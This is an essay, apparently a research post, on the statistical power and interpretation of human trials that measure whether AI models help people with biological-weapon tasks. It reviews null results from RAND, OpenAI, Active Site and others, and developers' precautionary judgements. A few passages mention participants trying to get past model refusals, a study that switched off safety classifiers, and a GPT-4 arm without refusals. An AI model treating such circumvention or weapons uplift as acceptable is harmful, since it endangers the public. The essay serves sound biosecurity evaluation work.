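After this trial and other tests, however, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company couldn't rule out uplift at the level that calls for stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them. As in an equivalence test, the default changes only if the evidence rules out a dangerous uplift, so a small, imprecise trial leads to more caution. If precautions were required only after a significant result, a developer could avoid them by running small trials.

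Anthropic ran two more trials for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, gives some of the results. In the virology trial, people working with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for people with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. I doubt that Opus 4.6 helped people less than Opus 4.5 did, so differences of about one mistake may reflect who was in each group.

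### Why small trials exaggerate when they succeed

When the true effect is moderate, a small trial reaches significance mainly when chance inflates its estimate. The table shows how large this inflation is, assuming that AI raises scores by 0.5 standard deviations and that researchers test at the 5% significance level.

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate |
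|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 1.24 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 25 | 42% | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 75 | 86% | 0.32 | 0.54 |

With ten people per group, even the smallest statistically significant estimate overstates the true effect by three-quarters, and the average significant estimate is more than twice the true effect. This exaggeration nearly disappears with 75 people per group.

The exaggeration comes from selecting results by significance. If a developer publishes every trial with its interval, the estimates are too high about as often as they are too low. The bias returns when readers remember only the significant results, or when a study measures five outcomes and only the significant one appears in the abstract. The 0.88 points in OpenAI's study may be inflated by similar selection, since people discuss that figure because it was the largest.

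This also explains how small trials can appear to contradict each other. If AI raised scores by half a standard deviation in every laboratory, and each trial compared groups of ten, one trial in five would report a gain of about 1.1 standard deviations and the other four would report no significant effect. A reader might attribute the disagreement to differences between the models or participants, even though chance alone could produce it.

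### What the published null results rule out

The table covers the best-known null results on AI and biological risk. "Detectable effect" means the smallest effect each study had 80% power to find. The Active Site figure uses that trial's one-sided test, and the others use a two-sided test.

| Study | People and tasks | Models | Difference with AI (95% interval) | Detectable effect | What the interval rules out |
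|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 12 teams of three, four scenarios | Two unnamed models, summer 2023 | −0.22 of 9 points (−1.25 to 0.80) | 1.4 points | A gain of 1 point, narrowly, but not half a point |
| OpenAI, experts, 2024 | 50 people, five tasks | GPT-4 without refusals | +0.88 of 10 points (within −0.2 to 1.9) | At most 1.5 points | A gain of 2 points, but not 1 |
| OpenAI, students, 2024 | 50 people, five tasks | Standard GPT-4 | +0.25 of 10 points (about −0.8 to 1.3) | About 1.5 points | A gain of 2 points, but probably not 1 |
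| Los Alamos, 2025 | Ten people, one protocol | o1 | +20 percentage points (−32 to +60) | None | Almost nothing; a doubling is possible |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 people, three core tasks as one outcome | Mid-2025 models from three developers | −1.4 percentage points (−10 to +7) | About 15 percentage points | A rise of 15 points, but not a doubling |
| Long-Form Virology, 2026 | 15 people, one task in six parts | Several mid-2025 models | −0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about −0.27 to 0.18) | About 0.3 | Probably a gain of 0.3, but not 0.1 |

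Three of these intervals are reconstructions. The two for OpenAI are based on the footnote and assume that it refers to the experts and that students' scores varied about as much. The one for Long-Form Virology assumes that scores had a standard deviation of 0.2. Participants without AI already averaged 0.58 on that task, so AI couldn't have doubled the average score.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often null results in uplift research come from studies that were too small. None of the six results in this table rules out a moderate gain, meaning a doubling of the success rate or half a standard deviation on a score. All except the Los Alamos result probably rule out a very large gain. But six results from five studies are not a representative sample, and developers may have run trials they never described publicly.

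Low power doesn't mean the studies missed a real benefit from AI. In three of the six results, people with AI did slightly worse. Walsh notes that with many more participants, the same differences in the RAND and OpenAI studies could have been statistically significant. For RAND, the significant finding would have been that AI makes plans worse.

Reviews can make such results sound stronger than they are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) says that controlled studies "found limited evidence" of a substantial increase in threat-related capability beyond what the internet already allows. These early studies mostly provided little evidence either way, but a reader could take the phrase to mean that the increase is small.

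The same review contrasts Active Site's null result with the odds ratio of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues report, and suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. One significant result and one non-significant result don't establish a difference between the two effects, so the difference is worth testing directly. The odds ratio for Active Site's main outcome is about 0.78, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.0. The difference between the two odds ratios has a p-value of about 0.02, which supports the review's suggestion. But the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and definitions of success, so the digital setting may not fully explain the difference.

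### When more participants would not have helped

A trial can also miss an important uplift for reasons unrelated to the trial's size. Records of how people used the AI, and of how well the AI performs on its own, help tell these reasons apart.

| Possible reason | What to look for | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people or tasks | The interval includes an uplift that matters | A larger trial |
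| Weak model | The AI gives wrong advice even when people ask good questions | A newer model |
| Refusals | People spend time trying to get past safeguards | A version without safeguards |
| Poor use of the AI | The AI alone does much better than people using it | More training and practice |
| Task too hard | Almost nobody succeeds in either group | Partial credit, more time or an easier task |
| Task too easy | Most people succeed without AI | A harder task |

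**Weak models.** *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a re-analysis of the Active Site trial by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, provides the clearest evidence. It examines the cloning task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a set of 17 before joining them in the laboratory. Choosing the pieces requires only computer work, so it should suit a language model.

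Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials, 12 made both products. Participants' notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did. The original analysis made poor laboratory skills look like the main obstacle because it found that 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones.

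If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 32% of the AI arm would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet arm. These estimates are probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, but they show how wrong advice could hide an uplift. A trial of the same models with ten times as many people would have estimated the effect of that advice more precisely, but participants would still have received the wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

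Refusals probably held back OpenAI's students and some of RAND's teams. Active Site switched off the models' safety classifiers, so refusals are less likely to explain its result.

**Poor use of the AI** is harder to judge. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model alone scored 0.49 on molecular biology questions, while novices with AI averaged 0.25. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a sick cell culture might have helped a model diagnose the problem. METR suggests that trials may understate what models can do in practice because many participants are slow to learn how to use the models.

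Active Site participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but this null result is itself weak. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a wide interval from 0.71 to 2.73. People who struggled may also have asked the AI for more help, which would hide any benefit.

Whether participants' poor use of the model counts as a flaw depends on what the trial is meant to measure. Bad prompts should be included when measuring what today's novices gain, but a trial of what a determined attacker could gain should give participants much more practice, because an attacker would have months to learn.

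Tasks that are too hard or too easy leave little room to see an effect. Only nine people completed Active Site's core sequence. In OpenAI's study, participants who missed an early step earned no points for later steps in the same section, so scores could stay low even when the AI had given them useful information. Very few participants in that study scored 9 or 10 on any task except ideation.

Long-Form Virology had several of these problems. Everyone received the key scientific paper, which made the task easier to do without AI. The instructions also accidentally omitted a required section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the last part. The researchers dropped those criteria for both groups, so this shouldn't have favoured either one. Results also varied between the parts, which the average doesn't show. People with AI did significantly better on the fourth part, while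 people without it did better on the second, third and fifth.

### Null results about older models

A null result applies only to the models tested, even if the trial was perfectly designed and its interval is narrow. RAND used models from summer 2023. OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 that couldn't browse the web or run code. Most of the work in the Active Site trial took place before GPT-5 came out.

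Anthropic now thinks that its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Reviewers at MCNAIR note that the company treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use known chemical or biological weapons. These are Anthropic's own precautionary judgements, and the reviewers urge the company to run more evaluations with human participants. But a null result from 2024 or 2025 is no reason to doubt these judgements, because it concerns much weaker systems.

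No trial of the strongest models from late 2026 seems to have produced a public null result. If one does, its interval will need the same check against the smallest uplift that matters. The older trials can still help plan it, because success rates without AI depend much less on which models exist. Before the Active Site trial, experts disagreed widely about how often novices would succeed with only the internet. A team that uses similar tasks can now start by assuming that 6.6% of the internet-only group will succeed, instead of 18.8%. It will still need its own internet-only group, because the participants and the internet will have changed.
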